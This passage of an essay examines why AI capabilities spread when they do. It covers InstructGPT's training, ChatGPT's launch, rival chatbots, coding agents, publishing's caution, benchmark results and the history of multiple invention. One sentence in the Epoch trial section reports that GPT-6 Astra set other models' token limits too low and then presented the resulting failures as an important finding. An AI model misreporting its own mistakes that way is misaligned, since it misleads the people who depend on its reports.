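First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, the texts that people type into a model. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and repeated this for thousands of prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers to a prompt score a and b, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a contractor will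 prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a−b)))

There is a 73% chance that a contractor will prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another, and an 88% chance if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the researchers trained it to write answers that score highly.

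The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors compared the models' answers to the same prompts and preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT was as large as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time.

The results were similar when the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They did this because customers had written most of the original prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers also hired new contractors who had played no part in the training, in case the first team had trained InstructGPT to match its own tastes. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first team had.

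### Was GPT-3 already useful in 2020?

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described training GPT-3 to follow instructions as a way to "unlock" abilities that the model already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that this training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the original training.

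The experiment gives a rough idea of how much a skilled user could have gotten from GPT-3 without the extra training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of a prompt so that GPT-3 would follow instructions. With the best text they found, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. By the formula above, 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points and 71% to 0.9, so good prompting closed about half the gap. This estimate assumes that the contractors' preferences follow the formula, but it suggests that much of the capability was available in 2020 to people who knew how to prompt for it.

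Some researchers saw what language models could do before chatbots spread. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 researchers for a 2025 oral history of natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on tasks from recent students' dissertations. Work that had taken a student five years now seemed reproducible in a month. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the same university, recalled that "it almost was like we had a secret" and that he could amaze people just by bringing them over to a laptop.

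Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, found GPT-3's common sense "about two-thirds good", which was exciting for a researcher but would have been poor for a product. Nazneen Rajani, who now runs an AI company, remembered that GPT-3 would answer no when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI could hardly have offered such a model to the public as a helpful assistant. The extra training therefore probably mattered both because it made the model easier to use and because it made OpenAI more willing to let everybody use it.

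The small model's result is surprising because it suggests that size was not the main obstacle. OpenAI had a language model of about that size, GPT-2, in 2019. It had also helped to pioneer training on human preferences. According to Ouyang and colleagues, researchers first used this method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and later on models that summarise text. So OpenAI might have been able to build a small instruction-following model by 2020.

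However, an answer that contractors prefer to GPT-3's is not necessarily good enough for regular use. A small model can beat a large one by attempting a task that the large one ignores, and still get the facts wrong. In a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size without the extra training. The larger versions improved, and on tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but even the lower rate would annoy many users.

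The useful capability therefore arrived in stages. In 2020 an expert could demonstrate it. By January 2021 OpenAI was offering some customers an early InstructGPT, trained only to imitate the contractors' written answers. A year later the full method had been shown to work, and OpenAI's default model was one that followed instructions. On this reading, the wait for a trigger lasted between 10 and 22 months, and the rest of the time since June 2020 was the lag between a first working version and a useful product.

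### What was new in November 2022?

People have credited ChatGPT's success to its training on human ratings, a better model, the chat format and free access. Only the chat format and free access were clearly new for OpenAI when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT used the same training methods as the earlier InstructGPT, with small differences in the data, and its underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022.

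Trainers wrote dialogues to adapt the model to conversation, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it also turned into dialogues. A user could now ask a follow-up question or complain about an answer without writing a new prompt. The training also seems to have improved some answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, which asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. But OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT did better.

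Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team that worked on this kind of training, said of ChatGPT that "it's not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". Purohit (2024) quotes this in *The Psychology of Viral Technologies* to argue that OpenAI had merely put an existing capability into a familiar form, as Apple did with the Macintosh. But Leike went on to attribute ChatGPT's popularity to both the chat format and the work of making the model do what people want. He had some reason to stress that work, since he helped lead the InstructGPT project, but his remark still only partly supports Purohit's argument.

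By late 2022, price was less of an obstacle than in 2020. At 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, 150 pages cost about $2. Many people would probably have paid that to try ChatGPT if they had known what it could do, but few people look for entertainment or essay help on a website for developers. Free access mattered partly because anyone who read about ChatGPT could try it within minutes and then show it to someone else.

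A price might have kept many people from using chatbots regularly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about 6% of users were paying. A price would keep away fewer than the other 94%, since some of them would pay if there were no free version.

ChatGPT's chat format and free access arrived on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at ChatGPT alone. The effects would have been easier to separate if OpenAI had first made the Playground free or offered ChatGPT only to paying customers. Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from what other companies had built by then.

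### The chatbots that came close

Meta had released a free chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. It ran on a model with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, but it often gave odd or offensive replies and never became popular. A free chatbot with a large model was therefore not enough for wide use, and InstructGPT had already shown that a well-trained model was not enough either, at least when a company sold it mainly to developers. Good training and a free chatbot were complements, like the camera and the film in Kapoor's comparison, and ChatGPT was the first widely available general assistant to combine them.

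Meta tried again on 15 November 2022 with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Anyone could try it free on a website, and Meta advertised it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles. Scientists found that it wrote convincing nonsense, including invented references, and Meta took the site down after three days.

ChatGPT had the same flaw. On launch day, OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and called the release a research preview. The warning may have helped, because people forgive more errors in an experiment than in a scientific tool. Galactica suggests that not just any free language model could easily have triggered the spread of chatbots, even in the same month. It is weak evidence about public demand, though, because Meta withdrew it in response to criticism, and it was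 neither a general assistant nor trained on human ratings.

Google had a much closer substitute in LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, which it announced in May 2021. It also used human ratings to improve LaMDA. But until ChatGPT came out, Google let outsiders try LaMDA only in a few restricted demonstrations. Its managers told employees in December 2022 that giving people wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. Google released a chatbot based on LaMDA, called Bard, in March 2023.

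LaMDA's existence implies that another company could have supplied the technology behind ChatGPT, but it is less clear that Google would have launched a similar chatbot if OpenAI hadn't. Bard was a response to ChatGPT, so its release date doesn't show how long Google would otherwise have waited. Google earned its money from a trusted search engine, so it had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than OpenAI did. Not all of LaMDA's creators shared this caution. Two left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened a free chatbot service in September 2022, though it offered conversations with invented or famous characters rather than general help.

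The best evidence that chatbots could have taken off a few months sooner is that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, finished training the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the summer of 2022. It held Claude back from public release to do more safety testing and because it did not want to start a race between AI companies.

An earlier release by Anthropic might have looked more like GPT-3's than ChatGPT's. When the company launched Claude in March 2023, it first offered the model to businesses and approved users, and it didn't open a public website in the United States and Britain until July. By late 2022 at least three companies could build a good general chatbot, but only OpenAI had decided to let the public use one freely.

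OpenAI's decision surprised even people who knew the models well. Callison-Burch told Quanta Magazine, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did." Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week after the launch, someone asked whether it would be the field's last. These recollections date from more than two years later, and the most dramatic ones are the most likely to be quoted. But they fit with the reaction at OpenAI, and they make it unlikely that a rival would have copied the plan simply because its success was obvious in advance.

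### How many people came, and how many stayed?

ChatGPT had more than a million registered users within five days of its release, and the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives weekly figures for the following years from OpenAI's own records. Later totals come from the company's announcements, as reported in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) for October 2025, by CTV News for February 2026, and in the Serbian news report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026) for the latest total.

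| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Over 100 million |
| November 2024 | Almost 350 million |
| July 2025 | Over 700 million |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | Over 1.2 billion |

These figures somewhat overstate the number of people, because one person can have two accounts. The launch directly explains only a small part of the growth, since more than nine-tenths of the increase came after the first year. ChatGPT gained about 250 million weekly users in its second year, about 450 million in the next ten months, and about 400 million in the twelve months after that. Growth sped up and then began to slow, as the Bass curve predicts for a single launch without any later trigger.

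ChatGPT could spread this fast partly because people already had the devices and networks it needed, but that also made it easy to abandon. Evans argued from surveys in *The AI summer* (July 2024) that most people who had tried it had used it once or twice, or came back only every couple of weeks. The surveys also showed little growth in active users over the previous 9 to 12 months. As Evans admits, someone who has paid $650 for a smartphone is much less likely to give it up than someone who has spent five minutes on a website.

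OpenAI's records look more favourable, though they measure something different. Chatterji and colleagues counted the messages sent by the earliest group of users. The total fell somewhat during 2023, started to grow again in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025. Both accounts can be right, because the total could rise even if most of the first visitors left, as long as the rest wrote enough additional messages.

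Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages per user grew in every group, regardless of when its members had joined. This average is weak evidence that people got more out of ChatGPT over time. It includes only those still active in a given week, so it rises when occasional users leave, even if nobody changes their habits. Counting how many members of each group were still active after a month or a year would show what share of people kept using ChatGPT. The rise in the earliest group's total messages is better evidence that people got more out of it, because people who leave can only lower the total.

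Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in use to better models and to people slowly finding new uses for what the models could already do. New features may also have helped. When OpenAI added better image generation in the spring of 2025, the share of messages about images and other media jumped, then fell back but stayed above its old level. ChatGPT's first users used it only somewhat less in 2023, whereas they would probably have left, as AutoGPT's users did, if novelty had been its only attraction. This suggests that for many of them the model of late 2022 was already past the threshold.

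## Why are some present AI capabilities little used, and is a trigger what they lack?

ChatGPT made it common to ask a computer questions, but AI models can now do many other things that few people use them for. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified tasks from an accounting benchmark, a standard test for AI models. The accountants scored 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which sells tests and training data to AI developers, and the tasks were better defined than much of an accountant's work. Even so, it is odd that AI adds little, if anything, to US productivity growth, which Barton calls a paradox.

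The gap between AI capability and use is hard to measure by occupation because, for most jobs, nobody has good figures on what AI can do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that current public benchmarks cover only 208 of 923 US occupations. They cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries.

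Official figures on AI use are too broad to help much. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, just under 10% of firms reported using AI in August 2025. About a quarter of firms in the information industry did, compared with a few per cent of hotels and restaurants. But the information industry includes both software companies, where AI has spread very fast, and book publishers, where many people resist it. Explaining why the two differ requires other evidence.

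### How coding agents took off

A coding agent changes software by itself. It reads the existing files, edits them, runs the program to see whether it works, and tries again if it doesn't. The start-up Cognition announced one called Devin in March 2024. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released Codex in April, and Anthropic opened Claude Code to everyone in May.

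The best-known measure of what such agents can do is the "time horizon" of METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The table lists time horizons alongside revenue from Claude Code, which Anthropic announced as a yearly rate. The time horizons for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

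| Date | Release | Longest time horizon | Claude Code's yearly revenue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May 2025 | Claude Code | About 1 hour | Just starting |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Over $2.5 billion |

The time horizons are rough estimates. METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6, so the plausible range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, since it rises when the same people spend more. But Anthropic said in February 2026 that the number of weekly users had also doubled since 1 January.

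By the spring of 2026, engineers running several agents at once could easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Agents needed so much computing power that the rent for four-year-old AI chips, which had been falling, began to rise sharply. Many engineers also wanted these tools. Several at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch from Claude to Google's own tools.

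Neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 set off the adoption of coding agents, though some users remember one release as the turning point. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, writes that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 "started everything", which may be true of one person's work. But Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, only a week before Anthropic announced that use had doubled since the start of the year. Opus 4.5, released in late November, fits the timing of that surge better, but by then Claude Code was already earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release.

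The launch of Claude Code itself is a better candidate for a trigger, since it gave programmers a working agent they could use straight away. But a launch in early 2025 doesn't explain why growth sped up about a year later. Steady improvement explains this, because as agents became able to finish longer tasks, more programmers found them good enough to use, and existing users found more work to give them.

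A model release is hard to classify in the trends-and-triggers model because it is both a dated event and the way the trend reaches users. Models improve in the laboratory from week to week, but customers get the improvement all at once. Anthropic alone released at least seven models between February and November 2026. Whenever use of its agents sped up in that time, a new model had recently come out, and someone could call it the trigger. Jozefiak names two more from the same twelve months, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

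### What book publishers are worried about

Many people in book publishing already use AI, though the field is often described as refusing it. In a Book Industry Study Group survey that Publishers Weekly reported in 2025, nearly half of book professionals used AI tools for work, and 98% had significant concerns about AI.

Those concerns affect what people use AI for. At three of the largest US publishers, publicity and back-cover text are among the most common uses, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), which summarises *WIRED* magazine's interviews with more than two dozen workers there. Hachette says it supports AI for running the business but not for creative work. Some editors at HarperCollins asked to paste a whole manuscript into a public chatbot, but the company's lawyers refused. Literary agents now add contract clauses that forbid publishers from putting an author's text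 into a language model.

Authors have also put pressure on publishers in public. In June 2025 more than 70 published an open letter asking publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines", and over 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within a day (Michigan Public, 2025). The publishing journalist Jane Friedman, quoted in Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026), says publishers are also struggling to work out how much AI help would cost them more in sales than it saved.

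Poor quality is also an obstacle. Bestselling authors complained to WIRED that AI tools in their publishers' workflow had led to invented quotations, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. But quality alone can't explain the publishers' caution, because people who publish their own books have been much less cautious. Self-published titles in the United States rose by 39% in 2025 to 3.5 million, and The Week's *When bots write books* attributes the boom largely to AI. Although the number of titles doesn't show whether anyone reads them, it shows that the same capability can spread quickly in one part of a field and slowly in another, depending on who risks losing a reputation, a contract or an author.

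AI has a positive net benefit for many self-publishers, but for a large publisher the loss of trust may outweigh the benefit. A better model would increase the benefit without preventing that loss. An agreed rule about how much AI help a book may contain, and what the publisher must disclose, might prevent some of it. A trigger could therefore plausibly matter in publishing, though it would be an agreement or a court ruling rather than a new product.

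### Is the capability as complete as tests suggest?

Perhaps people rarely use some AI capabilities because AI doesn't quite have them. The Remote Labor Index tests this with paid freelance work, such as architectural drawings, animation, product design and data analysis. It has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the index is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

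The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the following summer (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*), and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even after this rise, the best model's work fell short of the professional's on most projects.

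The research group Epoch AI ran a similar trial on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research. Epoch's staff marked the results as they would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best average to 82% in November, but that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

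Meeting 82% of the requirements doesn't save 82% of the work, because somebody has to find the other 18%. Suppose a task takes a person h hours and checking an AI's attempt takes c hours. If the attempt is good enough with probability p, and the person otherwise has to do the task from scratch, the expected time with AI is

c + (1 − p)·h

This is less than h only if p is greater than c/h. For example, if a model succeeds at a ten-hour task 41% of the time and checking takes one hour, the expected time is 6.9 hours, so using AI saves about three hours. If checking takes five hours, the expected time is 10.9 hours, and the person would do better without AI. People will save more than this if they can repair a failed attempt, but may lose far more if they overlook a mistake.

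Coding agents came into wide use first partly because their work is easier to check. Programmers can run a program and its automatic tests in minutes, although the tests don't catch everything. A client who orders a building design may have to open the three-dimensional model and inspect it. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual model was misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do the checking in place of its human judges, but it passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as they did.

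Easy checking also makes the models better. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

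If incomplete capability is the main obstacle, use should start soon after a model becomes good enough, without any special event. At Epoch, for example, staff dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work. But this is only one task at an organisation that studies AI, and most employers would probably take longer to notice that a model had become good enough.

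### How long do people and organisations need?

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, thinks people are adopting AI at an entirely normal pace. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Vinsel describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people then learn. A few early adopters show what is possible to others, who try it themselves, keep what works for them and forget the rest. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to use, and cheap enough if price is an issue. Hype makes people experiment, but they end up trusting their own experience more than the hype.

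Historians, Vinsel's audience, are a good test of the argument. Vinsel says it is already clear that AI tools are useful for historical research, and some historians use them to search large archives. If most of their colleagues don't yet, a lack of capability doesn't fully explain why. They may not have seen the tools used on problems like their own. A demonstration by a respected colleague could change that, but demonstrations would reach one department or conference at a time, so adoption would grow gradually through many small triggers rather than one big one.

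Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on organisations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate stages much like Schumpeter's. They expect AI products to take decades to spread because firms and institutions have to change how they work, as factory owners had to redesign their buildings for electric motors. Safety rules slow the spread further in fields where a mistake can do serious harm.

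Publishing fits this account well, since much of what holds back AI use there is in contracts and legal advice. Coding also fits, though less obviously. Large companies took up agents within months, but they had less to reorganise. Software teams already reviewed each other's changes and kept every earlier version, so they could check or undo an agent's work just as they would a colleague's. Most professions have no such system. A hospital or law firm would have to decide who checks the AI's work and who is to blame when it is wrong.

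Vinsel's explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's imply different levels of AI use in new organisations. If individual learning is the bottleneck, a firm founded this year should use AI only slightly more than an old firm with similar staff. If reorganisation is the bottleneck, the new firm should use AI much more, because it has no old routines to replace. A survey comparing firms of different ages in the same trade could help show which explanation is right.

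### Are waits getting shorter?

All of these explanations allow for long waits, but many people in AI doubt that waits can stay long when the technology improves so fast. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The doubling time is more certain than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, each of which changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

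Prices are falling even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a new level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

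If the price of a capability falls 13-fold a year, a one-off cut of half makes it worthwhile only about three months sooner. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its best public model by 20%, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). That cut equals about one month of the trend. At that rate, a capability that is little used only because it costs ten times too much will probably become worthwhile in less than a year without a trigger.

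The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how quickly work can cross this line. Its projects were worth $600 on average. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each, and 15.8% of the results were good enough, so an acceptable project could cost about $950, including failed attempts. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, it would cost about $360. The comparison leaves out the cost of checking, and many attempts will have used less than the full budget. Still, AI may have gone from more expensive than a freelancer to cheaper in about five months.

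The benchmark prices overstate how much cheaper AI has become for people who want the best model. Second Thoughts notes that last year's capabilities get cheap while the newest ones get more expensive, and its writer pays $400 a month for two companies' tools. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, note that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Roodman and Bye themselves warn that a benchmark score is an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in practice. Employers also pay people to check the AI's work, and those wages are not falling 13-fold a year as the benchmark prices are.

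Fast improvement therefore shortens the waits that better or cheaper models can end. It does much less for waits that depend on contracts, legal responsibility or what readers will accept, and it may even lengthen some if firms hold out for the next version. In publishing, a new generation of workers may not speed adoption either. Jane Friedman writes that people early in their publishing careers are more likely to dislike AI, though she thinks the big publishers will inevitably have their own AI systems.

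### Does an order to use AI count as a trigger?

Many people now use AI because their employer told them to. According to Parekh, leaders at HarperCollins bought licences for Claude, then realised they did not know how to put it to use. They "voluntold" dozens of employees to become AI Champions, who were to meet monthly to find uses. Simon & Schuster also pushed AI, but retreated somewhat after staff complained and now says its approved tools are optional. IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports that staff at the three publishers also worry about copyright, surveillance and their jobs.

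Vinsel points out that when managers force a tool on their staff, the managers are the ones who decide to adopt it. On that view, an order to use AI is the adoption itself, though it looks like a trigger because it has a date and use may well jump after it. The trigger, if there was one, is whatever persuaded the managers, which could have been a convincing trial, pressure from investors or the fear of falling behind a rival. The order is a trigger only for the employees, who will now be in trouble with their boss if they don't use AI.

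For them it works like the passing shocks in the earlier arithmetic, so they will keep using the tool only if they come to find it useful. We can't tell whether they do from the number of licences or tokens. Meta announced in 2025 that it would grade employees on what they achieved with AI, and by June 2026, as the bills rose sharply, it was moving to cap how much AI they used. Use seems to have risen a lot, but Meta evidently did not think all of it was worth the money.

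Ordering employees to use AI could still work where the obstacle is coordination. An editor who records every decision in an AI system gains little if the rest of the office keeps its notes on paper, and only a manager can get everyone to switch at once. Orders work poorly where the tool isn't good enough, because employees then have to do the work and correct the AI's version as well. To tell these cases apart, a firm could require AI in some teams and only offer it in others, then lift the requirement after six months and see who keeps using it.

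## Would adoption have come without the trigger?

A firm that requires AI in some teams and only offers it in others can compare them to see what the requirement changed. Most triggers happen once and affect everyone, so people have to estimate what would have happened without them. The technology may have been about to spread anyway, in which case the trigger changed only how people explain its adoption. Otherwise, the trigger may have changed when the technology became widely used, or which of several competing technologies did.

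These answers would be easy to tell apart if the event happened in only one of two similar countries. If adoption took off in both at the same time, the event made no difference. If the other country took up the same technology six years later, the event brought adoption forward by about six years. If the other country settled on a different technology and kept it, the event probably determined which technology was adopted. In practice, countries copy each other, which makes an event look less important than it was. They also have different needs, so they may choose different technologies for reasons unrelated to the event.

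Usually there is no second country, so historians look for rivals who were about to do the same thing.

### Inventions with several inventors

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), Ogburn took the list as evidence that inventions depend more on a society's existing knowledge and needs than on great individuals. On this view, if Newton had died, Leibniz would have discovered calculus, and if neither had lived, some other mathematician would have. By the mid-1940s Ogburn was more cautious and described technology as a matter of probability, somewhere between inevitability and choice.

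The list includes both discoveries made almost simultaneously and discoveries made decades apart. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876, whereas Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865 and nobody rediscovered them until 1900. A second inventor proves that the first was not strictly necessary, but only the gap between them suggests how much later the invention would have come without the first.

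The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). People tend to drop a problem when somebody else publishes the answer, so several others may have been close to a discovery credited to one person. This is plausible, but it makes Merton's claim hard to disprove, because a discovery with a single known author no longer counts against it.

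Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also points out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If it takes twenty capable people to make a solution likely within ten years, and a funder avoids duplication by paying for only one team, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" in that time. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them, so on his view a genius mostly changes when discoveries are made.

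The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) goes further in *Convergence*, a chapter of the book *What Technology Wants*. He argues that once the supporting technologies exist, the next invention is inevitable in its general idea, though not in its details. By this argument, someone would have invented the electric light bulb even without Edison, though its design might have been different.

One of Kelly's best examples is the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States found it while secrecy kept them apart. Only two used it in experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. The use of the formula was not inevitable, even if its discovery was, and a trigger for adoption affects use.

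Kelly also compares continents that had little contact in prehistory. An archaeologist had listed 53 innovations that arose independently in three regions, and Kelly found that they appeared in nearly the same order in each, with a correlation of 0.93. However, the list leaves out everything that only one region invented, so it can't show how often regions invented different things. A shared order also doesn't imply shared dates, since two regions could follow the same sequence thousands of years apart.

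Kelly's statistical evidence can be read the other way. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 cases and found that the number of independent discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. If an average of m people find each idea in a given period, the share of ideas that exactly k people find is

e^(−m)·m^k / k!

When m is 1, 26% of ideas are found by two or more people, 37% by one person, and 37% by nobody. When m is 3, 5% are found by nobody. So many ideas can be missed even when the list of multiple discoveries is long, and no list would include the missed ones. Kelly admits that indisputable proof of inevitability would require running history again.

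### How common are they?

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's also leave out inventions that only one person made, so they can't show how common multiple invention is. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) avoids this by starting from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, a list compiled for another purpose. Of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, 105 had more than one serious effort or workable description, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. The rate was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and didn't clearly change over time.

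The 72 cases, or 38%, are the more useful figure because the larger count includes ideas that nobody could yet have built. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a kind of transistor in 1926, but it almost certainly would not have worked with the materials of the time, and Bell Labs did not file its own patent until 1948. If a second person had the idea, somebody would probably have had it eventually, but we can infer little about when.

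For ordinary research, the rates are far lower. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure them. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they work out, teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. At the US patent office, about 0.02% of successful applications were involved in formal disputes over who invented something first. Potter's rate is probably higher because important problems attract more people. Clancy reports that proteins several teams worked on drew more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17 for the others.

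These rates roughly indicate how long the loss of one inventor would delay an invention. If there is a chance h each year that somebody else makes the invention, the average wait is 1/h years.

| Chance each year that someone else succeeds | Average wait | Chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 years | 60% |
| 10% | 10 years | 12% |
| 50% | 2 years | Almost nil |

Clancy's 10% is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows that an invention that would have come anyway could still have come ten years later. People who argue for inevitability usually establish that the invention would have come, without settling how much later.

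The yearly chance, h, can change over time. It rises while a trend is making the invention easier, so the wait will be shorter than in the table, and it falls if researchers move on to other subjects.

### Did the rivals invent the same thing?

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the patent scholar Mark Lemley argues from such cases that almost all significant technologies have two or more nearly simultaneous inventors, and that the real exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors. *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011) disputes the facts of several cases, including Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt's steam engine and penicillin. In a later reply, Howells and Katznelson say invention is often a series of "related but different inventions", each building on the last. If so, removing one inventor from the series might delay all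 the later ones.

The same problem arises in science with the conservation of energy, a classic simultaneous discovery. Bowler and Morus (2020) note that its discoverers described their findings in different ways, and that the conserved quantity was called "energy" only late on. The causes a historian finds also depend on who counts as a discoverer. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied 12 pioneers to explain this case in 1959. A conference paper, *Kuhn Revisited* (2026), studies 20 and finds an appreciably different set of "trigger factors".

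The broader the definition of an invention, the more inventors it has. Kelly cites a history of the light bulb that names 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison. To replace its gas lamps, a household needed a durable bulb it could afford and a supply of electricity, and very few of the 23 came close to offering that. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that of the thousands of people who think of a possibility, perhaps one in ten works out how to do it, one in ten of those settles the practical details, one in ten of those gets it to work for long, and usually only one gets the world to adopt it.

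Hillis's numbers are a figure of speech, but he seems right that fewer people reach each later stage. This matters for triggers because counts of multiple invention mostly measure the early stages, where there are many substitutes. For the last stage, it is better to ask who else had a finished product and was willing to release it. So Google's and Anthropic's unreleased chatbots, and the networks that won image contests before AlexNet, are better evidence about those two triggers than any general rate of multiple invention.

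### When an accident picks the winner

In the examples so far, the rivals would have led to roughly the same outcome. According to the theory of path dependence, the outcome might have been different, because small early events can decide which of several technologies people end up using.

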